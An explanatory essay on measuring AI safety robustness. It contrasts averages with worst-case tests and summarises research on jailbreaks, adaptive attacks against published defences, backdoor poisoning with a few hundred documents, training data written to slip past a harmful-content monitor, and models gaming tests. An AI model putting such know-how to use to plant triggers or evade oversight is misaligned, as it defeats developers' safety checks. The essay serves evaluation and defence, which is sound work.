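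A model that always gives its most probable reply will answer a repeated prompt the same way every time, so further attempts add no information. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this fault in their own experiment and reran it with random sampling. They recommend counting the distinct replies, but caution that a filter's standard refusal will also repeat.

Their results on Gemma-2-9B show how badly a per-try average can predict the outcome of repeated attempts. They gave an attacker 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests:

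| Defence | Single tries stopped | Requests broken within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges the request as part of its answer | 99.8% | 12 |
| A separate classifier screens the request | 95.6% | 10 |

The first defence let through about 20 tries in 10,000, spread over 12 requests, while the second let through about 440, concentrated on 10 requests. The first was over twenty times better per try but no better against a persistent attacker. The difference between 12 and 10 requests is too small to rank the defences. When a model gives its safety verdict as part of its sampled reply, each new try produces a new verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate, deterministic check, although they did not measure its cost or how often it blocks harmless requests.

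Severity matters here too. In a related test of the first defence on the same model, the attacker got past the defence on 15 requests, but only one produced operationally useful details.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

A developer who tests a model on a thousand requests and finds no failures may still want to know whether it will fail somewhere among millions. Using the cautious confidence bounds described earlier, the developer can conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than about 0.46% of requests fail, which still allows about 410 failures in 90,000.

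Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from the same sample by estimating how close each request came to failing. Each request i has its own probability pᵢ of producing the bad output. If each gets one reply, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%, even though no single request looks dangerous. More often, a few requests with unusually high probabilities account for much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability in a larger sample. They extend the trend in the ten highest probabilities from the test, assuming that −log p, where p is the probability for the worst request, shrinks by a constant factor each time the sample grows tenfold. If p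 is 0.01% for the worst of 100 requests and 0.1% for the worst of 1,000, the forecast is about 0.56% for 10,000 requests and 2.1% for 100,000.

The tests used Claude models and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts of misuse at 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, were that close 86% of the time. Some misses were large, and the average error across settings was a factor of about 50. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

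Forecasts like these assume that future requests resemble the test requests. Attackers who adapt to the model deliberately break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study such attackers.

### Attackers who adapt

A low success rate on a fixed collection of known jailbreaks is an average over a sample of past attacks, and a new attack need not resemble any of them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using methods adapted to each. They tried to cause whatever each defence was meant to prevent, either harmful replies or prompt injection, and set no tight limit on computation. The table gives their success rates for nine of the twelve.

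| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a fixed test, attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Circuit Breakers allows a rough comparison with random search, as Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 52% of requests using 10,000 random variations, while the adaptive attack succeeded on all of them.

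These attackers had advantages that a stranger on the internet may lack, such as seeing the filters' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters still stop unsophisticated attacks. Human attackers in the study did better than the automated search. In a contest with over 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

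An attack's objective can affect its success more than the number of search steps. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B behind a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text. With 100 search steps, an attack aimed at the model alone succeeded on only 8% of requests, so a developer who ran only that attack would have reported a strong defence. An attack aimed at both the model and the filter succeeded on 88% with the same number of steps, and on 99.3% with 500.

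Testers of image classifiers could catch such mistakes by letting the attacker change the picture without limit. The attack should then always succeed, so a failure means something is wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check does not work for language models, because even unlimited automated attacks often fail without considerable human effort. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, and an attack cannot move between them in small, continuous steps.

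The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested old attacks that use fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, on two newer frontier models. It made roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. These usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, so allowing more rewrites added little. With random variation, by contrast, the success rate rises slowly as the number of attempts grows.

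Developers now sometimes report results by number of attempts. VentureBeat describes the prompt injection results in the February 2026 system card (the developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

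Later models did better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. For Opus 5, released the following month, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the same attacker could break less than about 3.5% of similar ones, with 99% confidence. A better attacker could break more of them. In Gray Swan's general test, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These results don't show how Opus 5 would fare after 100 or 200 attempts.

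## Training data: random corruption and chosen examples

Prompt attacks act on a finished model, while changes to the training data affect the process that sets its weights. A tester can drop examples, add new ones, or corrupt the text or labels of existing ones. The tester picks the affected examples at random in the average-case test and picks whichever do the most harm in the worst-case test. The size of the perturbation is the number of examples affected, or their share of the dataset.

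Both tests take a lot of compute, because the tester has to train a model on the changed data before scoring it. The 44 clean draws that support a claim about 90% of perturbations would take 44 training runs. An exhaustive search for the worst set is infeasible even for small datasets. There are over a billion ways to drop 4 examples out of 400, and about 10²⁴² ways to drop 100 out of 10,000. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of each example separately and add up the estimates.

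### Influence scores

An example's influence score is the estimated change in a result when that example is dropped. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples whose influence scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and a tester drops 100 of them.

If the tester picks the 100 at random, the positive and negative scores mostly cancel, and the result typically shifts by s × √100, or 10s. The top 1% of a bell curve averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the 100 highest scores, which don't cancel, shifts the result by 100 × 2.67s, or 267s. The worst removal shifts the result about 27 times as much as a typical random one, and random draws would almost never come close to it.

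The geometry is the same as for random directions in weight space. The influence scores form a vector with 10,000 entries, and a second vector marks each dropped example with 1 and each kept example with 0. The cosine between the two vectors is typically 1/√10,000, or 0.01, for a random removal and 0.27 for the worst one.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, turned this idea into a worst-case test for statistical studies. Their method gives every data point a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the result changes as each weight falls. It then drops the small set of points with the largest effect in the chosen direction and reruns the analysis once without them. If the rerun reverses the study's conclusion, this proves that dropping a small set of points can reverse it. If the conclusion survives, dropping a different set might still reverse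 it, just as a chatbot that withstands one attack might fail under another.

Collecting more data protects a study against random losses of data but not against worst-case losses. In an average or a regression over N points, each point's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so s can be written as σ/N with σ roughly constant. The table compares the shift from dropping 1% of the data with the standard error, again for bell-curve scores.

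| Data points | Typical random removal | Worst removal | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001σ | 0.027σ | 0.01σ |
| 1 million | 0.0001σ | 0.027σ | 0.001σ |
| 100 million | 0.00001σ | 0.027σ | 0.0001σ |

With a million data points, an effect of 0.02σ is 20 standard errors from zero, which is highly significant, but dropping the 1% of points that most support the effect would reverse it. This can happen with no outliers and a correct statistical model, as long as the effect is small compared with σ.

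Broderick and colleagues found such cases in well-known economics studies. In Oregon, a lottery gave some low-income adults the chance to join Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Among those who took it up, the coverage raised the share who screened as not depressed by 7.8 percentage points (standard error 2.5). Dropping 220 chosen people, just under 1% of the sample, turned this into a statistically significant fall of 5.0 points. Dropping 123 chosen people brought the effect slightly below zero, while dropping 123 at random would typically move it by only about 0.2 points.

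In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on business profits. The original estimate was already too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which makes the change less surprising. Other results that Broderick and colleagues checked held even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

The method uses a linear approximation, which assumes that each example has the same effect whichever others the tester drops. Broderick and colleagues show that it works well for small removals and warn against trusting it for large ones. If the method finds no set that reverses a result, they take this only as evidence that no small set does. The approximation can also fail when a result is near a limit it cannot cross, such as zero for a variance. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) looks for cases where the approximation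 fails on ordinary datasets with no adversary, even when the tester drops very little. Neural networks are even harder to approximate, since a small change to the data can lead to quite different weights after training.

The same test applies to data for comparing AI systems. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) that dropping 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Removing two votes at random would pick that pair about once in 1.65 billion tries.

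MT-bench, which uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows how close the two leading models were, since rankings flip most easily when scores are nearly equal. A developer who chooses the safer of two models by a narrow margin could run the same check on the test requests.

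### Random labels and planted documents

Image classifiers can learn from data in which most of the labels are wrong, provided the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on a mix of correctly and randomly labelled images, then tested them on clean data. A network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one recognised 91% of MNIST's handwritten digits, and one trained with 10 random labels for every correct one reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

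This works because the correct class still gets the most labels on average. MNIST has ten classes, so of 100 random labels for a given digit, about 10 fall on each class, including the right one. Adding the one label that is certainly correct gives the right class about 11 labels and each wrong class about 10. This small lead is enough if there are sufficient examples, because the errors roughly cancel. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean examples when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

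Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With K classes and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are randomly changed, which is 90% for ten classes. Above that share, the correct label is no longer the most common one.

The guarantee no longer holds when someone chooses the errors. In the MNIST example, changing one of the 101 labels from the right class to a particular wrong one would put the wrong class ahead by 11 to 10. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assumed that no adversary chose the errors. When they skewed the errors towards one wrong class, accuracy held up until that class was almost as common as the right one.

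An attacker can plant a backdoor by corrupting far less than half of the training data, because the model only has to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how the number of malicious documents required changes with the size of the model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models, covering every size, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest of these had over 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. The other half were smaller models trained on half or double that amount per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to try to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

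A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

It is therefore misleading to state how much poison a model can tolerate as a percentage of its data. Suppose a developer finds that a 600-million-weight model withstands 0.001% poison. That is about 71 documents of the average length in the experiment, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the 13-billion-weight model, 0.001% is about 1,550 documents, six times the number that worked. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the larger model, that would be about 155,000 documents, which makes the attack look impractical.

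The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data meant to make it comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger, so a test on ordinary requests would not have revealed the problem.

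Planted documents probably succeed where random errors fail because each pairs the same trigger with the same behaviour, so their effects on the weights add up. Clean text seldom contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken those effects. The evidence covers only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching languages, in models much smaller than today's largest. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic safety training, so 250 documents may not be enough to compromise a finished chatbot.

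### Clean examples that strengthen the poison

The effect of poisoned examples can also depend on the clean data around them, so counting them is not always enough. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a harmless trait, answering in German. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers from a copy of the model told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for them included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists from the ordinary model, requested without that name, the new model answered in German to 72% of the test questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

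Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect, and adding more clean data did not fully explain it. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell to zero when all were poisoned or all were clean.

Adding up influence scores cannot describe this result. Neither the poisoned lists nor the clean ones have an effect alone, so adding their scores gives a predicted effect of zero for the mixture. A tester who started from the mixture could eliminate the German answers by removing either group, and would have to attribute the whole effect to whichever group they removed first.

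Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always occur together, so the network can attribute the German trait to either, and it is easier to attribute it to the task. The clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. When the clean examples match the poisoned ones closely, the share of the trait that the network expresses after seeing the name is

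L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c are constants for how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples are added. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%. But without clean data, the formula keeps L at about 0.03 or less for any number of poisoned examples, whereas a small Gemma model learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

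The same thing happened with misaligned behaviour. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its tests under a system prompt that asked it to. After fine-tuning on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before. When clean examples replaced four fifths of the poisoned ones, the average harmfulness of the training examples fell by about 80%, but the rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate was only 4.5%.

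These rates are the highest each run reached during training, averaged over three runs. The language-model experiments used only two small models. Clean data doesn't always strengthen the effect of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including those of Souly and colleagues, in which it weakened the effect or made no difference. The fine-tuning data in Souly and colleagues' experiments always included as many refusals without the trigger as poisoned examples with it, so it may already have contained the contrast the model needed. An auditor who tests a suspicious dataset on its own could still miss a backdoor that appears only after a developer mixes the dataset with other data.

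Many developers screen training data for harmful content, usually by judging each example. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a worst-case test of such a screen at Anthropic. They instructed a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those the company uses but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences. The test shows that data rated harmless can do harm, but it does not estimate how often ordinary data would do so.

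Filtering can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts from the fine-tuning data did not remove these behaviours, but keeping the prompts and having a different model write the replies did. A tester who only drops examples could therefore underestimate a set's influence on the model's behaviour.

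### Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on even ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals, and the size of the effect depends heavily on which examples are chosen. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) describes a search through harmless-looking data for the examples most likely to weaken refusals. Fine-tuning on the selected examples raised the attack success rate of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, from under 20% to over 70%. This was higher than the rate after fine-tuning on an openly harmful dataset of the same size, so a filter that removed only the openly harmful data would have let the more damaging set through.

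*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) compares selected examples with random ones. The experimenters fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from each of two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and scored the harmfulness of its replies, with 1 as the lowest score. After random selection, the scores were 1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly, below the 1.38 and 1.61 that followed fine-tuning on the full datasets. A tester who sampled 100 examples at random would have concluded that so little harmless data poses almost no risk, yet the paper finds that 100 well-chosen outliers severely damage the model's safety. (In this experiment, "harmless" means that the examples had passed a keyword filter, so some may have been less innocent than they looked.)

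Small, carefully chosen datasets can weaken a model's refusals because some harmless examples move the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones would. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore needs to test whether each fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, as well as screen the uploaded data. This test would catch a general loss of refusals, but it could miss a backdoor whose trigger the company doesn't know.

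## Which safety claims an average can support

Papers on safety basins often reason from "this model stays safe when its weights change at random" to "this model will stay safe when someone modifies or attacks it". Chen and colleagues make the argument openly for benign fine-tuning. If random directions do little harm within a certain range, they conjecture, benign fine-tuning should do no more harm than random noise. The argument depends on five premises:

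1. The random perturbations resemble the changes the model will meet.
2. They are about as large as those changes.
3. Safety declines smoothly as a perturbation grows, so a good score at the tested sizes leaves some margin.
4. Nobody selects a perturbation for the harm it does.
5. A model that scores higher than another under random perturbations will also be safer under the changes it meets.

The first four support a claim that a particular model will stay safe. The fifth supports only a comparison between models, but it could hold even where the others fail.

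### Testing the premises

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked out what would happen if a fine-tuning update were a small step in a random direction. The expected loss of safety would then depend on the average curvature, which is close to zero when a model has billions of weights and only a few steep directions. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, so real updates can't be much like random ones.

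Their explanation works even if the first training step is at right angles to every direction that matters for safety. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. Safety depends only on y, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. At the start, the loss falls fastest along x, so the first step changes only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss, so training starts to increase y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

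Springer and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks, assuming that safety is sensitive to changes in only a few directions and that the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards them. They call the damage inevitable under these conditions. However, they confirmed only the first condition in real models, because measuring the second takes too much computation. Their experiments also did not test the fourth-power law.

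No noise level can satisfy the second premise for weights. Noise as large as the weight change from Chen and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning run hardly moves the weights in the direction of that change. Noise large enough to move them that far in that direction would be roughly 25 times the radius at which the model stops working.

The third premise conflicts with the basin maps, in which refusals hold steady and then collapse almost at once. The model's preference for refusing may still decline smoothly while the refusal rate holds steady. *When Safety Routing Breaks* measures a refusal margin, which is the model's score for the most likely refusing first token minus its score for the most likely complying one. If the margin shrinks from 6 to 0.5, the refusal rate stays the same, but the next small change may turn the refusal into compliance.

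Low curvature around the original model doesn't show that its refusals will survive fine-tuning. In the same paper, training on 10,000 safety examples made a Llama model's refusals about a hundred times less sensitive to small weight changes in most layers, even in the steepest direction. Fine-tuning that model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples still raised the attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%. The sensitivity measure uses gradients, which shrink when the model already assigns its refusal a probability near 1, so a low value may reflect that high probability more than resistance to larger changes.

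The fourth premise is false for any model whose weights are public. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, searching 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

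People can also select harmful perturbations without meaning to. A user who rewords a refused question until the model answers is searching through perturbations. A company does the same when it fine-tunes ten versions of a model and releases the one its testers find most helpful, which may be the one that refuses least.

The fifth premise would hold if every boundary were flat, but training on noise can reverse the ranking, as Rice and colleagues found with image classifiers. Which model looks safer may also depend on the attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Within ten steps, PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt, succeeded on 98% of requests against the original and 75% against the safety-trained one. For the gradient attack GCG, the figures were 36% and 67%, so on this measure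 the extra training appeared to make the model less safe.

Harmless changes to the input can reorder models too. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that a single kind of prompt change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports more stable rankings in some cases. Across 23 models, replacing words left the MMLU ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but moved GPT-4.1-Nano from 8th to 12th on a reading test. Both papers measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals.

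### How an averaged score misleads

An average over random directions can miss the few that cause failures. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a chosen 3% of a model's weights destroyed its refusals, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. A developer who tested only random removals would conclude that the model tolerates pruning, although real pruning methods don't choose weights at random.

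An average also depends on the range of noise levels it covers. Suppose model F refuses every harmful request up to a noise level of 0.1 and 40% of them from there to 0.5, while model G refuses 80% throughout. Over the whole range, F averages 52% and G averages 80%. But if the noise in actual use never exceeds 0.05, F is the safer model.

A model can pass every test and still be close to failing. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the standard Llama-3.1-8B chat model complied with 6.2% of harmful requests, and a version with 256 extra safety examples complied with none. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the standard model complied with 75.4% and the other with 85.7%. Ranking the models by their initial refusal rates would therefore have put the one less robust to fine-tuning first. Measuring refusal margins might have revealed the weakness, though the paper does not compare the two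 models' margins.

Broken replies can raise or lower the score. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) warns that its text classifier can flag repetitive or garbled text as harmful when a model breaks down. Peng and colleagues found the opposite error with the base version of LLaMA2, which has no safety training. The model sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and the keyword filter counted this as a refusal. If a model writes nonsense over a fifth of the tested range, counting that nonsense as safe instead of unsafe raises the average by 20 points.

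Averaging over prompts can conceal a complete failure on one subject. A model that refuses 490 of 500 harmful requests scores 98%, even if the ten it answers are the only ten about poisons. The average may also mix subjects that testers measure with very different reliability. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that, across 12 wordings of the judge's instructions applied to the same replies, the wording alone moved the measured harmful rate for copyright requests by 39.6 percentage points. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some developers never trained their models to refuse copyright requests, so a low score may reflect a design choice. They recommend separate scores for each type of harm.

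A correlation across very few models proves little. The claim that VISAGE predicts resistance to fine-tuning was first based on only two models. A score unrelated to resistance would rank three models correctly 17% of the time and four models 4% of the time. The chance of ranking all of them correctly falls below 1% only with five or more models.

Finally, developers can improve an average by training on it without improving the robustness it was supposed to indicate. Suppose the safety loss of a model with 1,000 weights has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 10 in each of the other 999, for a mean of about 11. Training that lowers the 999 smaller values to 1 reduces the mean to about 2, so the model looks more than five times as robust, even though the curvature is still 1,000 in the direction an attacker would use.

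### What selects the perturbation

Whether an average is the right measure depends mostly on how the perturbation comes about.

| Selector | Examples | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Hardware faults, rounding, ordinary rewording | Mean and tail over a realistic distribution |
| An optimiser with another aim | Fine-tuning on harmless data | Share of realistic training runs that stay safe, plus a safety test of each finished model |
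| An adversary | Attacks on open weights, jailbreak prompts | Lowest score found with a stated search budget, and a certificate where one exists |

The same physical change can belong in different rows. A bit flip, for example, belongs in the first row if it happens at random and in the last row if someone chooses it, because it is then an attack.

For the chance row, an average is the appropriate measure as long as the distribution of perturbations is realistic. Random noise may not be a realistic stand-in for rounding, as Kaya found, so the developer should test the actual rounded copies.

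Benign fine-tuning is the hardest case. Its updates follow a gradient, so testing with random noise underestimates the damage. Testing with the worst possible update overestimates it, because someone teaching a model to summarise contracts isn't trying to remove its refusals. The relevant distribution covers all the data future customers will train on and every setting they will use, and the developer can only guess at it.

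The same amount of data can produce very different results. *Benign Samples Matter!* found that 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples did almost no damage to Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 100 random Alpaca examples raised a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 0% to 83.0%. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced this only to 54.2%.

The training method accounts for some of the variation. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones, 100 examples raised compliance to 24.5% on the Llama model and 0.1% on a Qwen model with the same extra safety training. With 5,000 examples, the rates rose to 58.8% and 21.2%. A developer who tested only short LoRA runs on Qwen would have seen hardly any danger.

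Springer and colleagues tried to predict the damage with an overlap score, which measures how far a weight change extends into the directions where safety is most sensitive. In two small models, the score mostly separated damaging datasets from harmless ones when all the weights were trainable, but not clearly with LoRA. Calculating the score also requires the finished weight change, and by then the developer could test the model's refusals directly.

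The damage is often easy to repair. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A company that hosts its customers' models can therefore test each one and repair any that fail, without having to predict the failures.

### The case against worst-case measures

Worst-case tests also have problems, one of which is that some failure nearly always exists. If all 21 of Hossain and colleagues' models can become dangerous, a test that checks only whether a model can become dangerous gives them all the same result.

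The worst case matters when something is searching for failures, because even a rare one can then be enough to cause harm. Otherwise, what matters is how common failures are. Training selects models for their training scores rather than for deception, so the mere fact that a deceptive model is possible is little evidence of how likely training is to produce one. But a deceptive model might itself search for gaps in the tests and monitors around it, and then even rare gaps would matter. Rare gaps also matter if developers use a monitor's verdicts as a training reward, because training then reinforces any behaviour that the monitor wrongly approves.

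Other reasons for worst-case planning apply even when the worst is unlikely. Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper on every message because a method that survives this also works when nobody is listening. Similarly, a model whose lowest score is acceptable must also have an acceptable average, but an acceptable average doesn't guarantee an acceptable lowest score. Developers may also worry about many different failures, one of which may well happen even if each is unlikely.

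These arguments are less useful when no model can pass the worst-case test. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest measuring how much computation an attack takes instead of whether one exists. They count the arithmetic operations an attacker has used per request, on average, by the time the attack has worked on half of the requests. For GCG, the average was 20 trillion operations on the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, 174 trillion on the 3-billion version and 400 trillion on the 7-billion version.

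Measuring the compute an attack needs separates models that would all fail eventually, but the results need careful interpretation. Between the two larger models, the compute rose 2.3 times, about as much as the number of weights. Most of that increase probably comes from the larger model taking more compute to run, with little change in the number of steps the attack needed. The attacks also needed far too little compute to deter anyone, since ten steps of GCG took at most about three minutes per request on one GPU.

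Critics also object, correctly, that a worst-case result depends on the search budget, and the effect is sometimes large. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. Reporting results at several budgets lets readers see whether the score was still falling when the search stopped.

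Schwinn and colleagues propose a way to check how well an attack searches for jailbreaks. A tester trains a model to withhold a secret unless the prompt contains a particular trigger, so the tester knows that a successful prompt exists, and then runs the attack on the model. If the attack finds a successful prompt in only 30 of 100 such models, its failure to find a jailbreak in another model is weak evidence of safety. The check needs no judge because the tester can look for the secret in the reply.

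The choice of permitted perturbations can also look arbitrary. Limits on size made attacks on image classifiers measurable, but Schwinn and colleagues note that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes could still fail when a picture's colours or weather changed. For open weights, Hossain and colleagues' limit on lost capability is easier to justify than a limit on distance, since someone seeking harmful help needs a model that still works. An average also requires the tester to choose a set of perturbations, and to decide how likely each one is.

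The objection that attacks may not represent the risk in actual use is partly right. Rossolini's experiments showed that a strong attack can be a poor predictor of errors under noise, and a developer cannot infer from a lowest score of zero how many users will ever see a harmful reply. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own proposal, which is that simple, measurable tests may stop reflecting real threats. Their example is harmful requests reworded in the past tense, which got past most leading models although automated attacks had not revealed the weakness. An attack that requires access to the weights may also overstate the risk for a closed model. But these problems do not make an average over random perturbations a better guide to deliberate misuse. A more realistic test would give the attacker the access, skill and time that real attackers are likely to have.

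### A report for one invented model

Suppose a developer plans to offer model H, which has 8 billion weights, to business customers for fine-tuning, and is considering publishing the weights. The score is the percentage of 200 harmful requests that the model refuses, and the developer requires at least 95. People check the replies behind the lowest scores, and the developer counts broken replies separately. The report might contain the following:

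| | Random weight noise | Customers' fine-tuning | Hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Gaussian noise | Random sample of last year's customer datasets and training settings | None |
| Permitted set | Any weight change of the stated length | Training on up to 5,000 screened examples | Any change that costs at most 10% of general-knowledge accuracy |
| Radius | Length of the 4-bit rounding error | No limit; weights moved 0.1 to 4 | No limit; weights moved 0.3 in the worst run |
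| Budget | 459 draws | 60 training runs | 6 attacks, 40 settings each, up to 500 steps |
| Mean score | 98.4 | 91.4 | 22, over the lowest score from each attack |
| Tail average | 96.3 over the worst 5% | 41 over the worst 10% | None, because the runs are not random draws |
| Lowest score found | 95.5 | 12 | 6 |

All 459 noisy copies scored at least 95, so the developer can say with 99% confidence that more than 99% of such copies would score that high. But the real 4-bit copy scored 93, which fails the developer's own requirement, so the noise result can't justify releasing it.

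The mean of 91.4 for customers' fine-tuning poorly describes a typical run. Fifty-four of the 60 runs averaged 97, and the other six averaged 41. With 99% confidence, at most about 23% of similar runs would fall below 95, if next year's customers resemble last year's. The developer could reasonably offer fine-tuning if every customer's model must pass a refusal test before it goes live.

For hostile fine-tuning, an attacker who tries more settings may get a score below 6, and no result in the other two columns offsets a score that low. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who wants to can remove the refusals, so the decision should rest on how much harm the model could do without them. If the developer keeps the weights private, the main threat is jailbreak prompts, which need a separate test with its own limit on the number of tries.
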